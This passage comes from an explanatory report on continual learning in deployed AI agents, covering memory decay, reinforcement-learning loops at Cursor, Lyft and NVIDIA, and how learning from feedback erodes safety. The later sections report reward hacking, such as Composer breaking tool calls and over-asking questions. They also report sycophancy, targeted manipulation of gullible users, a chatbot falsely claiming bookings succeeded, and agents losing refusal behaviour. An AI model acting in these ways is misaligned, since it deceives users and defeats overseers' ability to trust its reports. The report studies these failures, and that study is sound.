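The operator therefore needs to know what share of the failures are repeats. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 200 wrong. If 150 of those errors come from recurring situations and lessons prevent half of them, the agent makes 75 fewer errors. But if the same lessons mislead the agent in 1% of the 9,800 cases it used to get right, they add 98 errors. An agent that is already reliable has much less to gain and more to lose from new lessons than one that fails most of its tasks.

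### How stored memory decays

A lesson that was right when the agent wrote it can become useless or harmful later. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions of work such as research, planning and software development. Their benchmark, AgingBench, separates four kinds of decay:

- *Compression* loses details when the agent summarises or rewrites its memory. "Ask about card disputes before refunding" might become "check payment details".
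- *Interference* occurs when the right entry is still there but similar ones crowd it out. A search for the kettle supplier's return address might bring up five other suppliers' addresses.
- *Revision* failures occur when a fact changes and the agent uses the old version, such as a thirty-day refund period that is now fourteen days.
- *Maintenance* failures follow an event such as replacing the model that looks after the memory.

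The results below are for Claude Haiku 5.5, which both wrote the memories and answered the questions.

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory by session 50 | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw record | 0% | 29 points | 56% |
| MemoryOS, which extracts entries and searches them | 0% | 22 points | 81% |
| A summary rewritten within a length limit | 88% | 23 points | 13% |
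| Notes the model manages itself | 1% | 3 points | 4% |

Systems that keep everything tend to return outdated facts, while the rewritten summary is more up to date but loses most of what it once held. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system is best at everything, but the self-managed notes come close in this table. Their performance depends heavily on the quality of the model that writes them. With the older GPT-4o-mini, the same system lost 76% of the facts and gave old values for half of those that had changed.

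Changing the model caused little trouble for systems that search stored entries, but could seriously damage memories that a model keeps rewriting. In one test that began with Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the model at session 30 increased the loss of stored facts by 64 percentage points. This can happen even if the new model is no worse overall, because it may summarise differently.

These failures are hard to notice because the agent usually gives a confident answer with the wrong value in it. The figures also probably overstate how well agents do in real work, because the test questions named the fact they were about, while a working agent has to realise that it needs the fact. Accuracy fell when the researchers instead asked for a task that depended on a stored fact, such as an email to "my gym". The kettle customer's request was similar, because nothing in it pointed to card disputes.

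In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise a list of 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of its length, then asked it about 20 of the facts. It answered 40% correctly and replied that it didn't have the information for the rest. With only 20 questions, the true figure could be between about 19% and 64%, but a summary that short was bound to leave out most of the numbers.

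Their second test used information more like the lessons an agent learns. They scattered 20 project decisions through a long conversation, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. The model then alternated between summarising the conversation and continuing the work. After one summary 91% of the decisions remained, after two 62%, and after three 46%. This time the model gave no sign that anything was missing, and used ordinary defaults in place of the lost decisions.

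Unusual instructions are most at risk of being lost, as Guo and colleagues also found when models repeatedly rewrote skill documents. Many safety rules are of this kind. An agent may also refuse fewer harmful requests as its memory grows, even if no rule has been lost.

Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a separate database entry, looked up by an exact key. Their system answered every question correctly, but so did an ordinary search over the original drug facts. Search failed only when they filled the database with near-identical entries, and then it found the right one 20% of the time. Most of the benefit on the drug facts therefore came from keeping the originals, which a shop can do with any storage system. The shop could keep each lesson with the ticket that led to it and rebuild summaries from those records instead of from earlier summaries.

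Some information, such as counts, doesn't belong in an agent's memory. In AgingBench, systems that search their memory could hardly count, and counting accuracy fell as the number of items grew even when the model could read the whole history. If the refund agent needs to know how many refunds a customer has had this year, it should query the payment database.

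## Learning through changes to the model itself

Some of what an agent could learn doesn't fit in a written lesson. After ten thousand claims, the refund agent might become good at telling a jar that cracked in the post from one that somebody hit with a hammer, but nobody could explain in a sentence how to do this. Training can store that skill in the model's weights, the θ in Lin and colleagues' formula.

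### The policy gradient

A common way to train on results is the *policy gradient*. The policy acts with some randomness, so it tries different actions in similar situations. The training program looks at the reward that followed each action, then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. In symbols,

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)]

J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns with weights θ, and ∇J(θ) is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s. The last term is the change in the weights that would most increase the log of the action's probability. E is the average over the situations and actions that occur while this policy runs. The program can estimate that average from logged episodes, without any information about how customers decide.

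The log has to come from the current policy. Suppose the refund agent asks for a photograph in 5% of claims. Photo requests then make up only 5% of the log, but the logarithm in the formula compensates by multiplying each one by 1/0.05, or 20. If an update raises the probability of asking to 20% and the program reuses the old log, photo requests still make up 5% of it, but the formula multiplies each by only 5. They then have a quarter of the influence they should have.

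Engineers therefore prefer *on-policy* data, which come from the version of the model they are about to update. They can correct older data by multiplying each action's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is 4 for the photo requests. But the corrected estimate becomes noisier as the two versions differ more.

### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach this. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion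 is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 20% chance of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is −0.05, so the model does better by showing nothing. At 40%, the expected reward is +0.15, so the model does better by showing it. The break-even point is 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

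In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival of Cursor, used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. The filter calculated a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was under 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to make this decision, so that it could use what the model had learned about code.

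The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the benefit came from having fewer to reject. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, rejections fell from 75 to about 54 for every hundred suggestions the old model would have made.

Each update makes the existing data out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can calculate the next update. This is why its cycle is short, at one and a half to two hours.

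### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, works over many steps and does most of its learning in simulation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model attempts each problem several times in simulated coding sessions, and the training program compares the attempts. Cursor can swap in newer weights partway through an attempt to keep the data close to on-policy.

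A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. In their post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues give this as the reason for also training on real users. Their cycle, as of March 2026, has five stages:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from these interactions.
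2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to change all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new version goes through regression tests. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Its median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting data from it.

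The whole cycle takes about five hours. In the live test of Composer 1.5, edits lasted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

These results suggest that real users provided information the simulations lacked. The gains are small for any one programmer but add up to a large number of edits across Cursor's traffic. If users had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82.

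But Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it doesn't say how many cycles the improvement took, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains keep accumulating or soon level off. The measures also closely resemble the rewards, and Composer found ways to raise its reward without writing better code. An agent could get more of its edits kept by attempting only safe ones. The number of bugs found a month later would be stronger evidence.

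Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each would learn from more relevant feedback but from much less of it, which is a drawback when the signal is so noisy.

### Lyft's drivers

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes Lyft's matching system, which also learns from live results but contains no language model. Every few seconds, Lyft scores the possible pairs of waiting riders and available drivers and finds the set of matches with the highest total score. The nearest driver is not always the best choice. A trip to an airport that is short of drivers, for example, has extra value because it brings one there.

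The system learns an estimate, V(s), of how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. A match scores well if the fare and the driver's prospects at the destination together exceed the driver's prospects at the starting point. In simplified form, each completed match updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γ^d × V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination, and d is the length of the trip. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later earnings count for less, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 a.m. can expect to earn $225. A $45 trip takes her to San Francisco, where drivers can expect $200. Without the discount, the fare and the expected earnings in San Francisco add up to $245, which is $20 more than the estimate for Oakland. If α is 0.1, the Oakland estimate rises by $2 to $227. The estimate falls when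 drivers wait without a rider.

Lyft computes the estimate as a weighted sum of values for zones, times and vehicle types. It decided against a deep neural network because that would not have been transparent enough for such a critical system. Engineers can draw the values on a map and check whether they make sense. The system can also update the values within seconds, while Cursor needs hours to update a large model.

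The new system was hard to test. In an ordinary A/B test, half of the riders would get the new system and half the old one, but both halves would share the same drivers. If the new system moved drivers to where people needed them, riders on the old system would benefit too.

Lyft's switchback experiments avoided this by giving a whole region the same system at any one time. In a simplified version, Lyft randomly picks which system runs in one time slot, then runs the other in the next. It reverses the order the following week, so that over the two weeks both systems run during the same hours of the week. Analysts discard the data from around each switch.

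After a switch to the new system, most measures took two to three hours to settle, so Lyft needed slots of more than four hours. A week has 168 one-hour slots but only 42 four-hour ones, so the experiments had to run longer.

With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. The $30 million in extra yearly revenue is an estimate from Lyft's internal models.

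Behdin and colleagues credit these gains to the system's ability to adapt. But the experiment tested two changes at once, because the new system also accounted for where a match would leave the driver, which the old one did not. A fixed table of driver values for each place and hour might have achieved part of the improvement. Lyft could have measured how much by adding a third condition with fixed values.

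### Training on the next reply

A customer-service agent mostly receives feedback in words, rather than in dollars like the fare Lyft receives for each trip. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on such feedback, using whatever follows each of its actions, such as the user's next reply or a tool result.

A judge model reads the agent's action and the reply to it, then rates the action as good, bad or neutral several times. The majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. Suppose the refund agent asks for an order number and the customer answers, "It's in my first message." The majority rating would be bad, which gives a reward of −1, and the hint might be "look for the order number in the conversation before asking".

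The training program then adds the hint to the original conversation and calculates how likely the same model is to produce each token of its reply. It then trains the model to match these probabilities more closely without the hint. The hint can therefore indicate which words to change, while the vote only rates the whole reply. Votes are available far more often, though, because most responses to the model contain no useful correction.

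Wang and colleagues tested the system with simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent was a small model with 4 billion weights. The researchers counted a preference as learned once the agent's first reply met it in three consecutive sessions, before the user had asked for it.

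| Method | Sessions needed when the users shared a model | Sessions needed when each user had a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |

*Averages over the three users and five runs.*

When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than using a memory. It was faster only when the users shared a model, which by then had learned from about 31 sessions in total. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences were related, so learning one helped with the others. Users with opposite preferences might have slowed each other down.

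The preferences were also simple matters of style, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens. Learning which refunds to grant would be harder, because the customer's next reply often doesn't show whether the decision was right.

Judging each step can help with credit assignment too. In a separate test, an agent that used tools to solve competition mathematics problems reached 25% accuracy when the reward included a judgment of each step, compared with 19% when the reward depended only on the final answer.

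### Learning from a single attempt

Many training methods, including Composer's in simulation, compare several attempts at the same task. The shop can't do this with live customers, because the grinder's owner will ask for her refund only once. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", presents a system that learns from a single attempt at each task. It keeps recent attempts in a store called a *replay buffer* and uses each one in several updates before discarding it.

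Reusing past attempts in training gets more out of each one, but the data become increasingly off-policy as the model changes. CLaaS corrects for this using the ratio of the probabilities that the new and old versions of the model assign to the same output, and it limits how far a single update can move those probabilities. With one training algorithm, performance improved as the age limit for reused data rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

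In the test, a model with 8 billion weights (the defender) had to follow a set of complicated rules while a second model (the attacker) tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The defender went through 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20, and after each block the researchers tested it on all five.

By the end, the best version of CLaaS followed the rules in 75.2% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model and 24.1% for a model that had earlier examples in its prompt. Like OpenClaw-RL, this version learned from written feedback as well as scores. Versions that used only scores reached 44% to 49%.

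On blocks it had not yet trained on, the best version averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for the model with examples in its prompt. Its learning therefore carried over to new cases, whereas lessons in memory hardly did in Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment. The difference is at least partly due to the tasks, because each banking request depended on its own rule, while learning to resist one manipulative user helps in resisting the next. The test was small, and Fallah and colleagues have not yet tried CLaaS on a wider range of agent tasks.

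### NVIDIA's retraining loop

At the chipmaker NVIDIA, people examine the feedback before any weights change. The company's assistant, NVInfo, answers employees' questions about topics like benefits, holidays and company policies. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles et al., 2025) describes one round of improvement. In the three months after release, users gave 729 answers a thumbs up and 495 a thumbs down. NVInfo receives about 2,000 queries a week, so users rated roughly one answer in twenty.

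The team then looked for the causes of the bad ratings. For example, when somebody asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, NVInfo sent the question to its component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. Such routing errors accounted for 26 of the 495 complaints. In an estimated 3.2% of cases, NVInfo had reworded the question wrongly before searching. The team also had a model look for routing errors, but only 32 of the 140 cases it flagged were real.

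The team trained smaller models on corrected examples and released them in stages. For routing, a model with 8 billion weights matched the 96% overall accuracy of the old model, which had 70 billion. The new model was also cheaper to run and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

Rewording accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. But the team generated all 5,000 training and test examples from four real mistakes, so this result may not hold for employees' actual questions. The other 91.5% of complaints had different causes, which the team did not address in this round.

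People could work out why an answer had failed, which a thumbs down doesn't reveal. They needed only a few dozen real mistakes, whereas Composer's cycle needs billions of tokens. However, the team found that reading even 250 complaints took so long that it wouldn't be practical at a larger scale. The refund shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, so its situation is much closer to NVIDIA's than to Cursor's. It could have people read its failures, but it would struggle to learn much from noisy ratings alone.

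### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Changing a model's weights can damage skills that nobody meant to change. A memory can store each lesson in its own entry, but a neural network uses the same weights for many skills. Suppose the shop trains its agent only on card disputes for a month. Every update adjusts the weights to handle disputes better, and no reward depends on how the agent handles exchanges or late parcels, so its performance on those may collapse.

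Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. They first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into three families. Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Regularization limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The third family adds capacity for new skills. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique that both CLaaS and NVIDIA's team used, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust the recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

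Forgetting can also be mild. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, trained agents to operate desktop software such as a spreadsheet, an email program and an astronomy viewer. Success on the target application rose by 3 to 29 percentage points, without catastrophic forgetting on the others. Only about 20% of the weights changed substantially, which may be why the agents kept their older skills. But the study covered only six applications, whereas Cursor's cycle allows more than thirty updates a week.

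Behdin and colleagues list maintaining plasticity as a separate problem. After long training on changing data, a network can become worse at learning anything new, even if it still performs well on old tasks. One cause is that some of its units stop responding to any input, so training can no longer adjust them.

If the refund agent lost plasticity, it might need 200 corrected cases to learn a new rule in its first month and 2,000 in its third year. Regression tests wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would still handle the old cases correctly, so the shop would have to track how many corrected cases each new rule takes. Developers can restore plasticity by retraining the original model on all the stored data. That fits easily into a loop like NVIDIA's, but it interrupts a loop that is supposed to learn continuously.

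### Weights or memory

No leading general-purpose model appears to update its weights continuously in public use. In January 2026, Transformer reported that the weights of frontier models stay frozen after deployment. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released as separate named versions. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic will keep it available until at least November 2027. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company could change a model's weights without announcing it.

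Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, argues that people trust current models partly because the weights don't change. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," he told his company's magazine. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users.

Google researchers have designed models that would learn while in use. Their Titans design puts a small module with changing weights next to a frozen main model. Their Nested Learning design lets different parts of a model change at different speeds, and its prototype had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

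The refund agent should keep the rule about card disputes in memory, because the rule fits in one sentence and is useful immediately. Recognising transport damage in a photograph depends on many weak cues, so the shop could train that skill into the agent's weights after auditing a few thousand claims.

| | Changing the weights | Changing memory or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours in Cursor's automatic loops, months in NVIDIA's | The next conversation |
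| Data needed | Usually many episodes, and more if the feedback is noisy | One correction can be enough |
| Reach | Everyone who uses those weights, including in situations nobody had in mind. A different model needs new training. | Only episodes in which the agent reads the lesson. A different model can often use it too. |
| Readability | Nobody can read the lesson in the weights, so developers have to test the model's behaviour. | Anyone can read the lesson, although the agent may not follow it. |
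| Ease of undoing | Developers can restore an earlier version, but this also removes everything the model has learned since. | Staff can delete a single entry, unless the agent has already merged it into a summary or other lessons. |

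## How learning from results can make an agent less safe

An agent that learns from its results can become less safe even as the metrics its operator tracks improve. This can happen in three ways. The feedback signal may reward the wrong thing, as when a refund agent learns to hand out refunds because customers rate them highly. Learning may also weaken the developer's earlier safety training, even if every lesson is true and harmless. Finally, someone may deliberately feed the agent false results, as when a fraud ring praises every refund it gets.

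Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If the shop had a perfect record of which refunds were right, its agent would have no reason to seek praise, but it might still become less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, found two ways to protect its reward in live use without writing better code. Jackson and colleagues describe both.

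Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. If it produced a call that the tool could not process, Cursor originally discarded the example from the training data. In a simplified version, a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts for nothing. If Composer's chance of success is p, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Cursor's Composer model began to break its tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt gets an average reward of −0.6, while a broken tool call gets 0. Training could make broken calls more likely without rewarding them, because making honest attempts at hard tasks less likely left more probability for everything else the model might do. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

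The other gap led to Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, while a question could not. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made a question worse than an edit, even when the request was clear. Without intervention, the rate of edits would have dropped steeply. Engineers saw the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

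Cursor Tab also gets a reward of 0 for showing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a question back loses time, and the reward didn't account for that lost time.

The refund agent could find similar gaps. If the shop excludes from training every conversation the agent passes to staff, the agent will learn to pass on angry customers. If wrong refunds count against it but slow ones don't, it will learn to delay refunds by asking customers for more photographs.

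### What ratings did to two chatbots

Composer's shortcuts mostly wasted people's time, but a faulty reward can do more harm when people talk to a model about their lives. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

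OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

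A small change in how the signals are weighted can reverse what the model learns. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while ratings score the flattering answer three points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and ratings have 10%, the honest answer scores higher by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the split is 70% and 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

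OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, but those tests did not measure sycophancy. In a trial, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the trial results. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

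Ratings had influenced the decision twice, because OpenAI also uses them to judge its trials. A trial that relies on the same signal as training is unlikely to reveal that signal's flaws.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. An experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on one reward, a prediction of whether the user would mark the reply with a heart emoji. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

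| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished, sometimes in several replies in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

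Rewarding predicted hearts also lowered safety scores in both versions. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering such examples out of the data barely helped. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages, which is a small gain for a 16% loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues thought the smaller weight gave a better balance.

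### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

Both chatbots changed how they treated users in general. A model that can tell its users apart may instead behave badly only with those who will reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users before either case became public.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with another model, which played the user and gave ratings, and training made well-rated replies more likely. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning they would approve if the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. Their background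 notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were described as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else proper advice. The notes did not have to mention gullibility, because the model could also use other differences between the two groups as cues.

Even a small group of gameable users can matter. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and a harmful reply gains one point with them and loses one with anyone else. Giving harmful replies to everyone changes a model's average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving them only to gameable users raises it by 0.02. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the reward offsets it. An operator who tracks the average rating would see almost no change.

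Standard tests did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data.

In another setting, which resembles the refund agent's work, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they were told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

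These experiments are two years old. Their largest model had 27 billion weights, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. Later work with larger models found a similar effect. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on conversations that biased users had preferred. These models became more dishonest under pressure than models trained on the preferences of normal users. The users were again simulated, so neither study establishes how often training on real ratings would have this effect.

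### Changing the people and data that judge the agent

In a third setting studied by Williams and colleagues, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which raised its ratings by leading more users to go ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but an agent can change the evidence it learns from in more ordinary ways.

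Perdomo and colleagues (2020) described the general effect mathematically and called it *performative prediction*, as *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts. When people act on a prediction, they can change the outcome it was meant to forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) therefore treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention, like introducing a new medicine or rule.

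Suppose the shop's agent predicts how likely a group of customers is to buy again, and gives better service to those with a high prediction. If it predicts a probability q, the share who return is

r = 0.2 + 0.6q

The agent first predicts that 80% of customers will return, and 68% do. It lowers its prediction to 68%, its service gets a little worse, and 61% return. This continues until the prediction and the result agree at 50%, which Perdomo and colleagues call a *performatively stable* point. The agent's forecasts are now accurate on average, but if it had treated every customer as certain to return, 80% would have returned.

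*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on outcomes it helped to shape while its *performative risk* is as high as possible. Performative risk is the average loss on the cases that arise when the predictor is in use. A good record of predictions is therefore weak evidence that an agent's decisions are good, because those decisions influenced the outcomes used to judge the predictions.

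*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns what each user likes might gradually shift those likes in a commercially useful direction. The paper offers no measurements to support this. It would be hard to test from ratings, since a user whose tastes had changed would report being satisfied.

A feedback loop can also form within a single long episode, even in an agent that never learns from one episode to the next. Pan and colleagues (2024) call this *in-context reward hacking*. Suppose the refund agent can see a live satisfaction score while it handles a complaint, and the score rises each time it offers more store credit. It might keep raising its offer until the conversation ends. Its weights and memory would be unchanged afterwards, but it could do the same with the next customer.

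### A memory full of praise

An agent with a memory can pick up a bad incentive without any training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) built forty cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, they wrote a history of what the agent had done for earlier users and how those users responded. They put this history into the agent's prompt in the format of an existing memory system and added a new request.

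Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had pleased people before in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. A customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for. A medical agent told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. Of the seven models tested, GPT-5 took such shortcuts least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. None of the models took these shortcuts without the history.

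The comparison with runs that had no history is good evidence that the stored praise caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote the histories to make a shortcut look attractive. In a real shop, the memory might also contain complaints from the finance team about unnecessary refunds. The result shows how models respond to a misleading record, but not how often real records are that misleading.

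In a smaller experiment, the history built up through simulated conversations. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it with the same ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs record that it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. This was one run with a model from 2024, but it shows that a single stored episode can be enough to make an agent much less safe.

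Liu and colleagues repeated the forty-case test on eleven newer models in early 2026. The table gives the share of cases in which the model responded unsafely.

| Field | Average without a history | Average with a history | GPT-5.2 with a history | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 50% | 0% |
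| Finance | 1% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models were not generally safer. GPT-5.2 went from no unsafe responses in customer service to ten out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its thinking mode on, had none in forty cases across all fields. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be up to about 7%, but the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and the other ten models is far too large to be luck. An agent can therefore have a memory without having this weakness.

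The sales figures need more caution because ten of the eleven models already behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of the sales cases without a history. Memory therefore explains only part of their unsafe behavior in those cases. Several researchers worked on both studies, and the 2026 test used only Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the responses.

### Losing the habit of refusing

The stored feedback in those histories favoured the wrong action, but an agent can also become less safe by learning from tasks where nothing was wrong. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of real software problems three times, storing the strategies it found useful. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had these strategies and 54.4% when it had them.

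Refusal is an imperfect measure of harm because an agent can fail at a malicious task without refusing it. After practising ordinary programming, the agent completed the malicious task in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%, and in another 25% it neither refused nor succeeded. Counting refusals therefore makes the decline in safety look about twice as large as counting completed attacks does, but by both measures the agent became much more willing to help an attacker.

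In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents lessons from harmless web tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without lessons and 51% with them. To check whether any longer prompt would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o carried out 38%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

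The researchers' explanation is that lessons from successful tasks describe how to get something done but almost never when to stop. For example, a lesson about lighting a stove is useful for cooking but dangerous if the user wants to start a fire. Retrieving more lessons at a time made agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless on its own. When agents also stored lessons from requests they had refused, they did less harm but began to refuse harmless requests too.

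Part of the measured decline in safety comes from an increase in skill. In Zhao and colleagues' household tests, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, occurred because the lessons had fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had been failing at the harmful task because of formatting errors and could now complete it. This still makes the agent more dangerous, but it had not become more willing to do harm.

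Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none of the shortcuts in Liu and colleagues' test, but harmless lessons made it somewhat less safe in this one. A model's resistance to misleading praise is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will keep its safety training.

Training the weights can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks of their own invention, mostly programming problems, and every model became less safe. Safety declined gradually in two models they followed over 200 training steps. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had avoided before.

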